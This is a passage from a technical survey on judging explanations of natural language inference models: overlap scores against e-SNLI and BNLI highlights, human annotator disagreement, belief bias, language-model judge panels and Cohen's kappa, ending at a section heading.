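The evaluators judged 20 items from each dataset, including five that the underlying NLI model had labelled correctly with and without the edits and five that it had labelled wrongly both times, so they saw explanations of both successes and failures. The highest agreement between any two evaluators was 57%, which *MorphNLI* describes as the upper end of moderate. If AREC's two annotators disagreed about as much, the large gap between DA and the other models would still be credible, but the smaller differences on non-entailed items would be hard to trust.

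In a separate task, evaluators ignored the label and tried to infer it from the edits alone, as in the guessing test. *MorphNLI* also reports that scores for GPT-4o's reasoning differed widely between MultiNLI and SICK, and presents this as support for the evaluators' suspicion that the model had overfitted.

For current language models, the practice most similar to AREC's rule is manually checking the chain-of-thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. According to Sun, evaluators check whether each step is correct, whether the steps are in a logical order, and whether they are sufficient to justify the answer. A chain that matched the professor and the lawyer but never mentioned the seeing would fail the last requirement, as DA's rationale does. But these evaluators read text that the model wrote, which may have little to do with how it reached the label, whereas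 AREC's annotators judged links whose effect on the output the researchers had measured.

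## How closely do models' reasons match the reasons people wrote down?

Asking people to judge every explanation is slow, and the results depend on who judges them. Instead, people can write down their own reasons for the correct label in advance, and a program can measure how closely each model's explanation matches those reasons. The same set of reasons can then be used to evaluate any number of models on thousands of items. But because the program compares words, an explanation scores well only if it matches a reason that somebody wrote down.

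Two studies of NLI models used this approach and came to different conclusions. Jiang and colleagues found that models whose alignments match people's reasons tend to be more accurate. Prasad, Nie and colleagues found no reliable link between this match and accuracy in general, and no link between it and HANS scores in their comparison of eight models.

### How e-SNLI recorded people's reasons

For *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues had 6,325 Mechanical Turk workers explain the labels of the SNLI corpus. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label. They first highlighted the words they considered essential for the label, then wrote an explanation that used at least half of those words with the same spelling. For example, given the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the contradictory hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed",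 a worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands.

Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment pairs, and at least one word in each sentence for contradiction pairs. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. A model that properly compares a neutral hypothesis with its premise therefore gets no credit for the premise words it uses.

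Camburu and colleagues also encouraged workers to focus on the non-obvious parts of a pair and skip words that the hypothesis repeats from the premise. A model with the overlap heuristic relies on these repeated words, so its rationales should match the highlights poorly. However, a sound model may need some of the same words, which would lower its agreement with the highlights too.

The web page rejected explanations that had fewer than three words, copied one of the sentences or added nothing to the highlighted words. The team also searched for uninformative templates, such as "just because" followed by the whole premise, and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that resembled one. In a manual check of 1,000 explanations, about 10% were wrong overall, and the error rate for entailment pairs was almost 20%. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation or test pair has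 three.

A small experiment suggests why recorded reasons might help expose shortcuts. Camburu and colleagues trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and the other to write the explanation. On the first 100 test items, the first network got 66 labels right, but the second earned only about 7 points out of 100 for correct explanations. Part of this gap is because explanations are harder to produce in general. The team's best network, which received both sentences, scored 64% for its explanations.

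### Token-F1 and IOU-F1

DeYoung and colleagues score the match between a rationale and human highlights in two ways. Both use precision, the share of the model's selection that matches the highlights, and recall, the share of the highlights that the model's selection matches. They combine the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that a worker highlighted *holds a stick* and *empty-handed* in the example above. A model's alignment rationale pairs *adult* with *adult* and *stick* with *empty-handed*. (Both the highlights and the rationale are invented.)

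Token-F1 counts single words. The rationale contains four words, with *adult* counted once in each sentence, and the worker highlighted four. Both sets include *stick* and *empty-handed*, so precision and recall are both 2/4, and Token-F1 is 0.5.

IOU-F1 compares unbroken runs of words. The intersection over union (IOU) of two runs is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in either. A run from the model counts as a match if its IOU with one of the worker's runs exceeds 0.5. *Empty-handed* matches exactly. *Stick* shares one word out of three with *holds a stick*, so its IOU is 0.33 and it doesn't match. One of the model's four runs matches, so precision is 0.25, and one of the worker's two runs matches, so recall is 0.5. This gives an IOU-F1 of 0.33.

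The pair *adult*–*adult* lowers both scores. But the sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same adult, so an annotator who applied AREC's completeness rule might have required that pair. One rationale can therefore do better on the yes-or-no check while a different one gets higher overlap scores.

Neither score depends on which words the model linked. A rationale that paired *adult* with *empty-handed* and *stick* with *adult* would get the same 0.5 and 0.33. Sun's results give an idea of how much difference the links can make. For phrase-pair explanations of BERT on SNLI, the best agreement with human annotations was 78.3% when only the words had to match and 57.4% when the links had to match as well. Some drop is inevitable because a single wrong word makes the whole pair wrong.

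DeYoung and colleagues score attributions, which rank all the words, by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the words people highlighted come near the top of the ranking. On e-SNLI, LIME scored 0.513, the plain gradient 0.416 and attention weights 0.395. A random ranking already scored 0.357, because the texts are short and people highlight about a quarter of the words.

### BNLI, where one word or phrase decides the label

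Workers chose which words to highlight in e-SNLI, but in BNLI the decisive words are the ones replaced to build the test set. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg introduced BNLI in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018). They took premises from SNLI's training data and replaced one word or short phrase in each to make a hypothesis, such as changing "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar." Three workers then checked every pair. All the replacement words occur in SNLI's training data, so a model cannot fail merely because a word is new to it.

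BNLI contains 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. Because of this imbalance, a model's accuracy depends heavily on which label it favors. A model that always followed the overlap heuristic would answer "entailment" nearly every time and score about 12%, while one that always answered "contradiction" would score 87%.

Jiang and colleagues treat the replaced phrase and its replacement as the human alignment for each pair. In their example, the premise is "This is water close to the woman" and the hypothesis is "This is water far away from the woman." *Close to* has two words and *far away from* has three, so the human alignment covers six word pairs. AREC's rationale contains two of the six. The paper scores it in three ways:

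- Max-F1 considers only the most important alignment in the rationale, which leave-one-out identifies. Here, that alignment consists of the two correct word pairs. Precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/6, so Max-F1 is (2 × 1 × ⅓) / (1 + ⅓) = 0.5.
- Exact-Inc is 1 if the rationale includes the whole human alignment and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0.
- Soft-Inc is the share of the human alignment that the rationale includes. Here it is 2/6, or 0.33.

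Exact-Inc and Soft-Inc do not penalise superfluous pairs. A rationale that kept every possible word pair would get a perfect score on both.

### How AREC's rationales scored

For e-SNLI, Jiang and colleagues used only contradictions, because these have highlights in both sentences, and reduced each alignment rationale to the words it contains. The table gives the average scores for all three models in percent. SNLI accuracy covers all three labels.

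| Model | SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI IOU-F1 | e-SNLI Token-F1 | BNLI accuracy | BNLI Max-F1 | BNLI Exact-Inc | BNLI Soft-Inc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 85.04 | 27.62 | 54.45 | 48.82 | 35.04 | 66.58 | 71.86 |
| ESIM | 87.78 | 20.44 | 44.57 | 67.09 | 49.90 | 83.11 | 89.01 |
| BERT | 90.27 | 30.24 | 60.52 | 95.40 | 64.05 | 89.50 | 93.11 |

On BNLI, every measure ranks the models in the same order as accuracy. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to find the right alignments distinguishes NLI models. Rationale size may explain some of ESIM's lead over DA, because AREC kept 11.0% of the word pairs for ESIM and only 6.8% for DA. It can't explain BERT's lead over ESIM, because BERT's rationales were smaller (8.3%) and still included the decisive pair more often.

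DA and ESIM often gave the wrong label even when their rationales included the whole decisive alignment. DA's rationales included it on 66.6% of the items, but DA labelled only 48.8% correctly, so this happened on at least 17.8% of them. The corresponding minimum for ESIM is 16.0%.

The BNLI paper offers a probable reason. Glockner and colleagues found that their version of DA was 46% accurate when the two contradictory words had moderately similar vectors, but only 20% accurate when the vectors were most similar. Countries and ordinal numbers were especially difficult, presumably because words such as *Mexico* and *Peru* appear in much the same contexts. A model can match such words with each other and still treat them as synonyms.

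A model that gives the right label and picks out the right pair of words may still lack general word knowledge. ESIM correctly labelled 98.5% of BNLI's contradictions when the same two words had appeared in at least 100 contradictions in its training data, but 40.2% when they had appeared in none. A rationale that contains the pair can't show whether the model memorized those two words or could infer the relation between new ones.

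The pattern does not hold on e-SNLI, where ESIM's Token-F1 is almost 10 points lower than DA's, even though ESIM is 2.7 points more accurate on SNLI. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ESIM makes up for worse alignments by modelling word order, which DA ignores. ESIM's word vectors also carry information from neighbouring words, which may distort the comparison, because AREC may keep *a* or *down* when the useful information came from a highlighted word beside it. ESIM's rationales on SNLI are also smaller than DA's, which probably lowers recall.

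BERT's Token-F1 of 60.5 should be judged against a realistic ceiling nearer 80 than 100, because people don't match the highlights perfectly either. DeYoung and colleagues compared each e-SNLI annotator with the majority of the three and found an average F1 of 0.80, which is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote is part of the majority. In *LiTEx* (2025), two people highlighted 201 e-SNLI items again, with the label and the written explanation in front of them. Their IOU was 0.89 with each other, but only 0.66 and 0.71 with the original highlights. For a single item, an IOU of 0.66 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.79.

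### Explanations from people who had fooled a model

e-SNLI's workers explained why a label is correct. In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, Prasad and co-authors were interested in a different sort of reason, namely what people expect to influence a model. They call their measure Importance Alignment, though it compares scores for single words and has nothing to do with matching words between sentences.

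Their explanations come from the Adversarial NLI (ANLI) dataset. Each annotator received a text and a label and tried to fool a model by writing a hypothesis for which it would predict a different label. Annotators wrote explanations only for the items that fooled the model, saying why the intended label was correct and why the model might have got it wrong.

To measure what the models used, the researchers applied Integrated Gradients, which scores each word's influence on the correct label. They ignored the signs of the scores, because the explanations mix reasons for the right answer with reasons for the mistake. To measure what people expected, they needed an importance score for each word of the input, and they derived it in three ways, which they call oracles:

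- The hard oracle gives a word 1 if it also occurs in the explanation and 0 if it does not. Very common words such as *the* always get 0.
- The soft oracle can take account of synonyms and paraphrases. The researchers trained a second network of the same design on the input together with an explanation. It had to predict the NLI label and whether the explanation belonged to that item. The Integrated Gradients scores of this network serve as the human scores.
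- For the expert oracle, three of the researchers marked the words that they believed the original annotator had considered important. A word's score is the share of the three who marked it. They did this for 60 items, 20 from each of ANLI's three rounds.

For every item, they calculated the correlation r between the model's scores and the human ones. Some correlation can arise for uninteresting reasons, for example if a model gives high scores to words in certain positions whatever the text. They therefore calculated a second correlation, r(random), using an explanation written for a different item, and subtracted it:

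score = tanh( average of [ arctanh(r) − arctanh(r(random)) ] )

The arctanh function stretches the scale of correlations so that averaging them is more statistically sound, and tanh converts the result back. If r is 0.45 and r(random) is 0.10 for a single item, the score is 0.37. A score of 0 means the model's scores match the right explanation no better than a random one.

The researchers tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, along with BInferSent, which reads words in order with LSTMs, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. They trained each model five times on SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI and an NLI version of FEVER. The table gives the scores for the 60 items, which every model had got wrong, and the accuracy on ANLI's whole development set.

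| Model | Hard | Soft | Expert | ANLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 48.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 50.5% |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 52.3% |
| BERT-large | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 49.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 55.4% |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 58.1% |
| BInferSent | 0.14 | −0.003 | 0.29 | 40.0% |
| Bag of words | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 35.8% |

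BERT-base scores highest on all three measures. Each base model also scores higher than its larger version. On the expert measure, the base models average 0.34 and the larger versions 0.23, a statistically significant difference. Small size alone does not explain this, because the two simplest models score lower than BERT-base. Integrated Gradients may also describe larger networks less accurately, so the scores can't show whether the models' reasons differ or only the quality of the explanations does.

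The scores depend heavily on how the researchers turned sentences into numbers. BERT-base gets 0.39 with the expert oracle but 0.21 with the hard one. The oracles also agree weakly with one another, as the experts' word scores correlate at 0.24 with the hard oracle's and 0.14 with the soft oracle's. A weak match between a model and the hard oracle may therefore mean only that the annotator used different words from those in the input.

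Prasad and colleagues found no significant correlation with overall HANS accuracy (0.04 for the hard oracle, −0.21 for the soft one and 0.23 for the expert one). In their separate results for HANS's three heuristics, only the correlation between the soft oracle and the subsequence items was significant at the usual 5% level. It was −0.39, so a better match went with lower accuracy. The paper's table contains 20 correlations with HANS, so chance would produce about one significant result.

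The expert measure correlated significantly with accuracy on ANLI (0.42), but only because of the bag-of-words model, which scores poorly on both. Without that model, the correlation was −0.04.

### Why the two studies point different ways

The results of Jiang and colleagues depend on the kind of match they measured. On BNLI, where they compared pairs of words, agreement and accuracy rose together. On e-SNLI, where they reduced the pairs to single words, ESIM was an exception. Prasad and colleagues used only single words. If NLI depends on which words a model compares, a score based on single words could easily miss a real connection between agreement and accuracy.

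The connection is also unusually easy to find in BNLI. The answer to each item depends on one alignment, so a model that misses it is unlikely to give the right answer for a good reason. ANLI's texts are longer, and its annotators looked for anything that would confuse a model, so the answer doesn't have to depend on a single word or pair.

Another difference is that Jiang and colleagues examined both right and wrong predictions, whereas Prasad and colleagues examined only wrong ones. If a model relies on good reasons when it is right and bad ones when it is wrong, the ANLI test would show only the bad ones. The model's correct predictions would raise its accuracy but not its measured match with the explanations. When the model is wrong, a good match is also harder to define, because each explanation covers both the correct inference and the suspected mistake. In addition, the annotators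 were describing the model they had fooled, which was not necessarily the one being tested.

Integrated Gradients may have weakened the connection further. It was among the least faithful methods in AREC's test, and if its scores are very noisy, they will correlate weakly with anything else. That test was on word pairs, though, and Integrated Gradients may do better with single words.

There are only six ways to rank three models, so a measure unrelated to accuracy would match the accuracy ranking by chance one time in six. The three BNLI measures all score the same rationales, so they don't count as three separate confirmations.

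The ERASER results of DeYoung and colleagues also suggest that a model can learn to match human highlights more closely without becoming much more accurate at the task. On e-SNLI, the two-network design of Lei and co-authors, trained on labels alone, reached an F1 of 0.90 for the labels and a Token-F1 of 0.38 against the human highlights. Training the first network on the highlights as well raised Token-F1 to 0.69, but label F1 only to 0.92. A pipeline of two BERT models matched the highlights equally well, at 0.70, but its label F1 was only 0.73.

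### Good reasons with low scores

An overlap score can also be low because the scoring is too strict. For *LIREx*, Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020) trained a network to predict which words of a hypothesis people would highlight for a given label. Its F1 on e-SNLI's test set was only 61.9. But when two annotators checked 100 random test items, they judged that 90.5% of the predicted rationales contained the key information from the human ones.

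One of their examples has the premise "A man wearing a red uniform and helmet stands on his motorbike" and the hypothesis "A man sitting in a car." *Car*, *a car*, *in a car* and *sitting in a car* are all reasonable highlights. If the worker chose *in a car* and the model chose *car*, precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and Token-F1 is 0.5. IOU is 1/3, so IOU-F1 is 0, the same score the model would get for highlighting something irrelevant.

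A more serious problem is that a pair can have two good reasons for its label. The man can't be in a car if he is on a motorbike, and he can't be sitting if he is standing. If the worker highlighted only *car*, a model that relied on *sitting* would score 0 on both measures, even though its reason is equally sound. The manual check would probably reject the model's rationale too, because it lacks the key word the worker chose.

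The 90.5% is a generous estimate. Zhao and Vydiswaran asked only whether the key information was present, so a rationale with many irrelevant words could pass. Their network had also learned to imitate highlights, and its output does not explain how any model chose a label. Still, the gap between 61.9 and 90.5 shows that people can accept most rationales even when the F1 is near 60. AREC's rationales for BERT also score near 60 on e-SNLI.

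For written explanations, overlap can have the opposite problem and make a model look better than it is. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict a label and write an explanation for it. They then compared each explanation with two human ones using BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words. The network scored 22.4, almost the same as the 22.5 for a third human explanation compared with the same two. But when the researchers read the network's explanations for 80 correctly labelled items, they judged only 35% of them correct. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this purpose and relied on human evaluation instead.

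### Evidence selected by language models

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison with e-SNLI to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, both small models by 2026 standards. They prompted each model to give a label, copy the exact words from the input that served as evidence, and write a short explanation. They then calculated the F1 between the evidence and the human reasons, using the same formula as Token-F1.

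On the English items, Qwen scored 0.595 with a label accuracy of 84.7%, and Llama scored 0.453 with 79.1%. Qwen's score is not comparable to the 60.5% that Banerjee and colleagues reported for BERT using AREC, although the two are close. They searched the input for words from the written explanations and treated those as the human evidence, instead of using e-SNLI's highlights. This search misses any reason that the worker paraphrased. Their items also include all three labels. Most importantly, AREC's rationales come from tests of what affects the model's output, whereas Qwen and Llama chose the evidence themselves.

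Banerjee and colleagues therefore also masked the chosen words and counted how often the label changed. They repeated the experiment with translated items, varying only the language of the explanation. When Llama explained its answers to Chinese items in English instead of Chinese, its agreement with the human evidence rose from 0.129 to 0.379. However, the share of its labels that depended on the chosen words fell from 63.5% to 57.3%, while accuracy stayed almost the same. Qwen's agreement on the Chinese items fell from 0.597 to 0.516 with the same switch to English.

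## How reliable are the human judgments?

The human agreement ratio and the overlap scores both depend on human judgments, so neither means much if other people, or the same people with different instructions, would have answered quite differently. There is good evidence on how much people disagree about NLI labels and the reasons for them. The most useful experiments on how instructions and the judges' own beliefs affect judgments used other language tasks, so their relevance to NLI is less certain.

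### Same label, different reason

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets, LiveNLI and VariErr, in which people labelled MultiNLI pairs and explained their choices. A trained annotator sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reason. Some rely on the text, such as the meaning of a word, the structure of a sentence, or the fact that something isn't mentioned. Others rely on outside facts or everyday inferences. A second annotator repeated the sorting for 100 explanations from each dataset. The two agreed well, with Cohen's kappa scores of 0.83 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

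The table covers four annotators per item in each dataset. "Same kind of reason" is the share of annotator pairs whose explanations fell into the same category.

| How the four labels split | VariErr, share of items | VariErr, same kind of reason | LiveNLI, share of items | LiveNLI, same kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 43.8% | 76% | 21.7% | 62% |
| Three and one | 29.0% | 60% | 34.8% | 56% |
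| Two and two | 23.4% | 56% | 23.5% | 60% |
| Two, one and one | 4.0% | 50% | 20.0% | 54% |

Even when all four annotators chose the same label, two of them gave different kinds of reason about a quarter of the time in VariErr and more than a third of the time in LiveNLI. Some of these differences may be small, because the categories of reason are coarse and each explanation could have only one. Two annotators whose explanations fell in the same category may also have had different words in mind.

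The premise of one LiveNLI item describes an author who begins with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management. The hypothesis is "The hunches provided by the author weren't realistic as it pertains to agency management." One annotator chose neutral because the premise gives no information about whether the hunches were realistic. Another gave practically the same reason but chose contradiction. Two others chose contradiction, one because the author had evidence for the hunches and the other because people who write about a subject usually know something about it.

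Annotators also have their own habits in explaining and labeling. In LiveNLI, one of the four annotators relied on everyday inferences in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. In VariErr, the share of neutral labels ranged from 44% to nearly 60% across annotators. The result of a check with only two judges, like AREC's, could therefore depend a good deal on who the judges are.

For an item like the one about the hunches, it makes little sense to speak of one correct decision process. AREC's acceptance rule requires every alignment needed for the correct prediction, but people disagree about both the prediction and the alignments it needs. Someone who chooses neutral because the premise omits something has no word pair to look for. This is less of a problem for HANS, because grammar determines the answers to most of its items. On ordinary NLI data, it would be more reasonable to ask judges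 whether a model's process is one of several acceptable ones.

### Can a model recover the label from people's rationales?

Researchers often use human highlights as the standard for a model's rationales. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) instead put the human highlights through the tests that models' rationales normally have to pass. They reversed the sufficiency score so that 1 is the best result:

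sufficiency = 1 − max(0, m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ)

With RoBERTa, the e-SNLI highlights scored 0.77, meaning that the probability fell by 0.23 on average when the model was given only the highlighted words instead of the whole text. Accuracy also dropped significantly. When Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on highlighted words alone, its accuracy on such input rose significantly. The highlights had not changed, so part of the original drop came from the unfamiliar form of the input.

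The improvement could also come from a new artifact, because a model trained on highlights could learn to infer the label from where and how much people had highlighted. For neutral pairs, e-SNLI's workers could highlight words only in the hypothesis, and the highlights cover about 40% of the words in entailed pairs but 16% in neutral ones.

A low score does not necessarily mean the worker chose badly. In one pair, the premise describes a man who sits on a couch, and the hypothesis is that he "is laying down on the couch". The worker highlighted *sits* and *laying*, as most people probably would. Sufficiency was only 0.002, even though removing the two words destroyed the prediction (comprehensiveness was 0.999). Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned that sitting and lying down exclude each other. The model may also simply have handled the input poorly because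 almost none of the text was left.

High scores can mislead as well. Carton and colleagues' RoBERTa leaned towards neutral even without any text, so an empty rationale could seem partly sufficient for a neutral prediction. They correct for this by comparing the rationale with an empty one:

normalised sufficiency = [ suff(r) − suff(empty) ] / [ 1 − suff(empty) ]

Suppose the model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.95 with the whole text, 0.75 with the highlights and 0.55 with no text. Sufficiency is 0.80, but an empty rationale already scores 0.60. The normalised score is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50, because the highlights recover only half of the probability that the text adds.

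The highlights also support judging pairs of words. When Carton and colleagues deleted random words from e-SNLI rationales, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness fell slowly. They interpret this as a sign that the highlighted words depend on each other.

Models respond to written explanations just as unpredictably. In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) added e-SNLI's human explanations to the input of a T5 model. Accuracy fell from 90.7% to 67.6% if the model had been trained without explanations, but reached 98.1% if it had been trained with them. The quality of the explanations was the same in both cases, so such a score depends heavily on whether the model was trained with explanations. Even the 98.1% doesn't prove that the explanations are good, because each worker wrote them to justify a label they already knew, and the wording can reveal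 that label.

### Workers and instructions

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested how much the highlights depend on the instructions and on who makes them. They used 100 film-review sentences from SST-2 and 100 multiple-choice commonsense questions from CoS-E. Mechanical Turk workers saw each text with its correct answer and marked the important words.

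Worker quality made a large difference. The site records how often earlier employers approved a worker's tasks. On CoS-E, about 17% of submissions were blank when Chiang and Lee required an approval rate above 80%, even though they had warned in the instructions that they would reject blank ones. With a threshold of 95%, about 1.7% were blank. But some workers at every level marked only the first word, or mostly punctuation and words such as *the*. Even the site's "Master" qualification did not exclude such workers, so Chiang and Lee chose workers by hand after a trial task.

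They then gave the selected workers different instructions for the same texts. The table shows four of the seven versions. The last two columns give the agreement (Cohen's kappa) between each of two attribution methods and the best-matching of three workers.

| Instruction | Words marked, SST-2 | Words marked, CoS-E | Plain gradient, SST-2 | Integrated Gradients, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words that support the answer | 36% | 32% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
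| Mark words critical for predicting the answer | 29% | 43% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Mark parts that support the answer, with examples of long phrases | 45% | 38% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The last instruction is the most precise. It produced the shortest highlights on both datasets and the best agreement between workers on SST-2. Adding examples to a vague instruction did not improve agreement. Integrated Gradients appeared more plausible than the plain gradient under the last instruction but less plausible under the other three, even though the model and its explanations were the same.

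The size of the effect on sentence pairs is unknown because Chiang and Lee did not test NLI, and many of their SST-2 results did not hold on CoS-E. They note that the e-SNLI paper describes its instructions in detail but not its workers' qualifications. The wording of AREC's acceptance rule could matter in the same way. A judge who takes "needed" to mean that the prediction would fail without a pair will accept short rationales, while one who expects a rationale to include every pair that supports the label will reject many of them.

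### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly. The same argument about cats is equally valid, but people call the one about birds invalid more often because they know that birds fly. Psychologists have found that time pressure makes the bias stronger, which matters for crowd workers who earn more by working faster.

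González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested whether this tendency affects studies of explanations. Participants predicted which words a reading comprehension model would select from a passage to answer a question, whether or not that answer was correct. Some saw the ten words with the highest attribution scores highlighted, and others saw no highlights. After submitting each prediction, participants saw the model's actual answer, so they could learn how it tended to respond.

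The experiment used two versions of BERT. One had learned the task properly and answered about 75% of the questions correctly. González and colleagues had trained the other to use a shortcut, which was to select the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. It answered only about 15% correctly. The table shows how often participants predicted each model's answer on ordinary questions.

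| What participants saw | Good model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 45% | 16% |
| Plain gradient | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84% | 58% |

Without highlights, people predicted that the shortcut model would give the correct answer 48% of the time, three times as often as they predicted the answer it actually gave. They saw the model's answer after every question but still did not work out its rule. Both kinds of highlight helped considerably, but which helped more depended on the model. Integrated Gradients was better for the good model, so a study using only that model would have favoured it. The plain gradient was better by 11 points for the shortcut model, where people could not rely on knowing the right answer.

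In a second experiment, participants saw the highlights of two models side by side and chose the model that would perform better. They chose correctly between the good model and the shortcut model 89% of the time with the plain gradient and 95% with Integrated Gradients. When González and colleagues replaced the shortcut model with a smaller BERT, whose F1 score was about 20 points below the good model's, accuracy fell to 52% with Integrated Gradients, barely above chance, but only to 85% with the plain gradient.

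González and colleagues attribute these reversals to belief bias. The experiments do not fully isolate that bias, because the models also differ in other ways and an attribution method may describe one model more accurately than it describes another. But the experiments do show that people can seem to understand a model when they are mostly relying on what they already know, and that this can change which explanation ranks best.

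Judges in an NLI study face a similar temptation. In the professor example from AREC's check, the label "entailment" is obviously right, so a judge who sees it may overlook that the verb pair is missing from the rationale. The judge then credits the rationale with their own reasoning.

Belief bias is a particular problem when the aim is to find shortcuts. On an ordinary test set, most decisions based on a shortcut come with a believable label, so the bias makes judges more lenient towards the model. Using items on which the shortcut fails removes this advantage, but judges who see the wrong label on those items may become too strict.

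### Language models as judges

Using language models instead of human judges would save money, avoid fatigue and make it practical to label thousands of items. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on NLI labels, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 1,000 MultiNLI items and 1,000 SNLI items from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels for each item. They drew roughly equal numbers from the items with low, medium and high human disagreement.

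The five judges with the highest individual accuracy, voting together, chose the most common human label on 73.3% of the MultiNLI items and 86.9% of the SNLI items. A vote of the best seven did slightly worse, with 72.2% and 85.9%. These figures are hard to compare with ordinary benchmark scores because the sample contains so many disputed items. A judge that misses the most common label may still agree with a large minority of people.

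More judges help less than one would expect, because the models tend to make mistakes on the same items. Li and colleagues estimate the number of effective votes, which is the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel:

effective votes = k / [ 1 + (k − 1) · φ ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If φ is 0, the 32 votes count as 32 independent votes, and if φ is 1, they count as one. The panel's 32 votes counted as 1.97 independent votes on MultiNLI and 2.23 on SNLI, which corresponds to average error correlations of about 0.49 and 0.43.

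The panel did somewhat better when Li and colleagues compared its full distribution of labels with that of the 100 people. On MultiNLI, it matched the human distribution as closely as a random sample of 2.3 people would, and on SNLI, as closely as a sample of 3.8. Li and colleagues project that even an unlimited number of similar models would raise these figures only to about 2.4 and 4.0.

Choosing more varied judges works better than adding more judges. Replacing up to two of the five best models with individually weaker ones raised accuracy by as much as 1.0 point on MultiNLI and 1.5 points on SNLI, because the replacements made different mistakes. Li and colleagues chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

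The judges in this study gave only labels, not assessments of explanations. Judging a decision process is a different task, and models could be better or worse at it. Shared errors would be a serious problem in that task. If the judge and the model under test both tend to predict entailment when the words match, the judge may approve the shortcut it is supposed to catch. On this evidence, a language model could help with screening, but people would still have to check a sample of its verdicts, especially on items where a known shortcut fails.

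### Designing a more reliable check

The formula for effective votes also applies to people. If the errors of any two human judges correlate at 0.2, two judges count as about 1.7 independent votes and five count as about 2.8. Recruiting people with different backgrounds should keep the correlation down, but a misleading instruction would raise it for everyone. With several judges, researchers can also report the split of opinion on each item, which an average doesn't show.

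They should report how far the judges agreed beyond chance too. Cohen's kappa does this for two judges:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement pₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators gave the same verdict. The expected agreement pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each said yes at the same rate, but independently of the other. The next table applies the formula to AREC's check on the 150 entailed HANS items. The total number of yes answers for each model is real, but the split between the two annotators is invented because Jiang and colleagues did not publish it.

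| Model | Both accept | Only one accepts | Both reject | pₒ | pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 134 | 7 + 7 | 2 | 0.907 | 0.887 | 0.17 |
| DA | 55 | 8 + 7 | 80 | 0.900 | 0.514 | 0.79 |

For BERT, each annotator accepts 141 rationales, or 94%. Two people who said yes at random 94% of the time would agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of the items, so the observed agreement of 90.7% is hardly better than chance. For DA, almost the same observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.79. The annotators rejected so few of BERT's rationales that there is too little data to tell whether they would recognise a bad one, so the low kappa for BERT doesn't mean that they were careless.

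Hiding the labels would reduce belief bias. A judge could first see only the two sentences and the word pairs, decide whether the pairs were adequate, and commit to that verdict before seeing the model's label, much as González and colleagues' participants committed to their predictions. Judges can still often work out the correct label and may assume that the model chose it, so the study should include many items that the model got wrong and tell the judges this without saying which ones.

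Including mismatched explanations would test whether the judges notice faults. Prasad and co-authors used a similar control for their automatic scores when they subtracted the match with an explanation written for another item. The simplest version for human judges shows a rationale from a different sentence pair, which any attentive judge should reject. A harder version removes one necessary match from a good rationale, such as *saw* with *saw* in the professor example. If judges accept 94% of a model's real rationales, that is much stronger evidence that the rationales are complete when they accept only 5% of the damaged ones than when they accept 60%, because at 60% they are missing most of the faults.

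## What does agreement with people prove about a model?

Suppose that careful judges accept nearly all of a model's explained decisions. It is tempting to conclude that the model reasons properly about the sentences, but that conclusion needs three premises:

1. The explanation is faithful, so the judges are assessing what the model actually did.
2. The judges' standard is right, so a process that they accept is a sound one.
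3. A shortcut would have produced a different explanation, which the judges would have rejected.

The last premise is easy to overlook because it can be false even when the explanation is perfectly faithful and the judges make no mistakes. An extreme case is a method that gives the same explanations whatever the model does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work on methods whose output stays the same when researchers randomize a model's weights. People could accept every explanation from such a method without learning anything about the model.

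### A shortcut with an acceptable explanation

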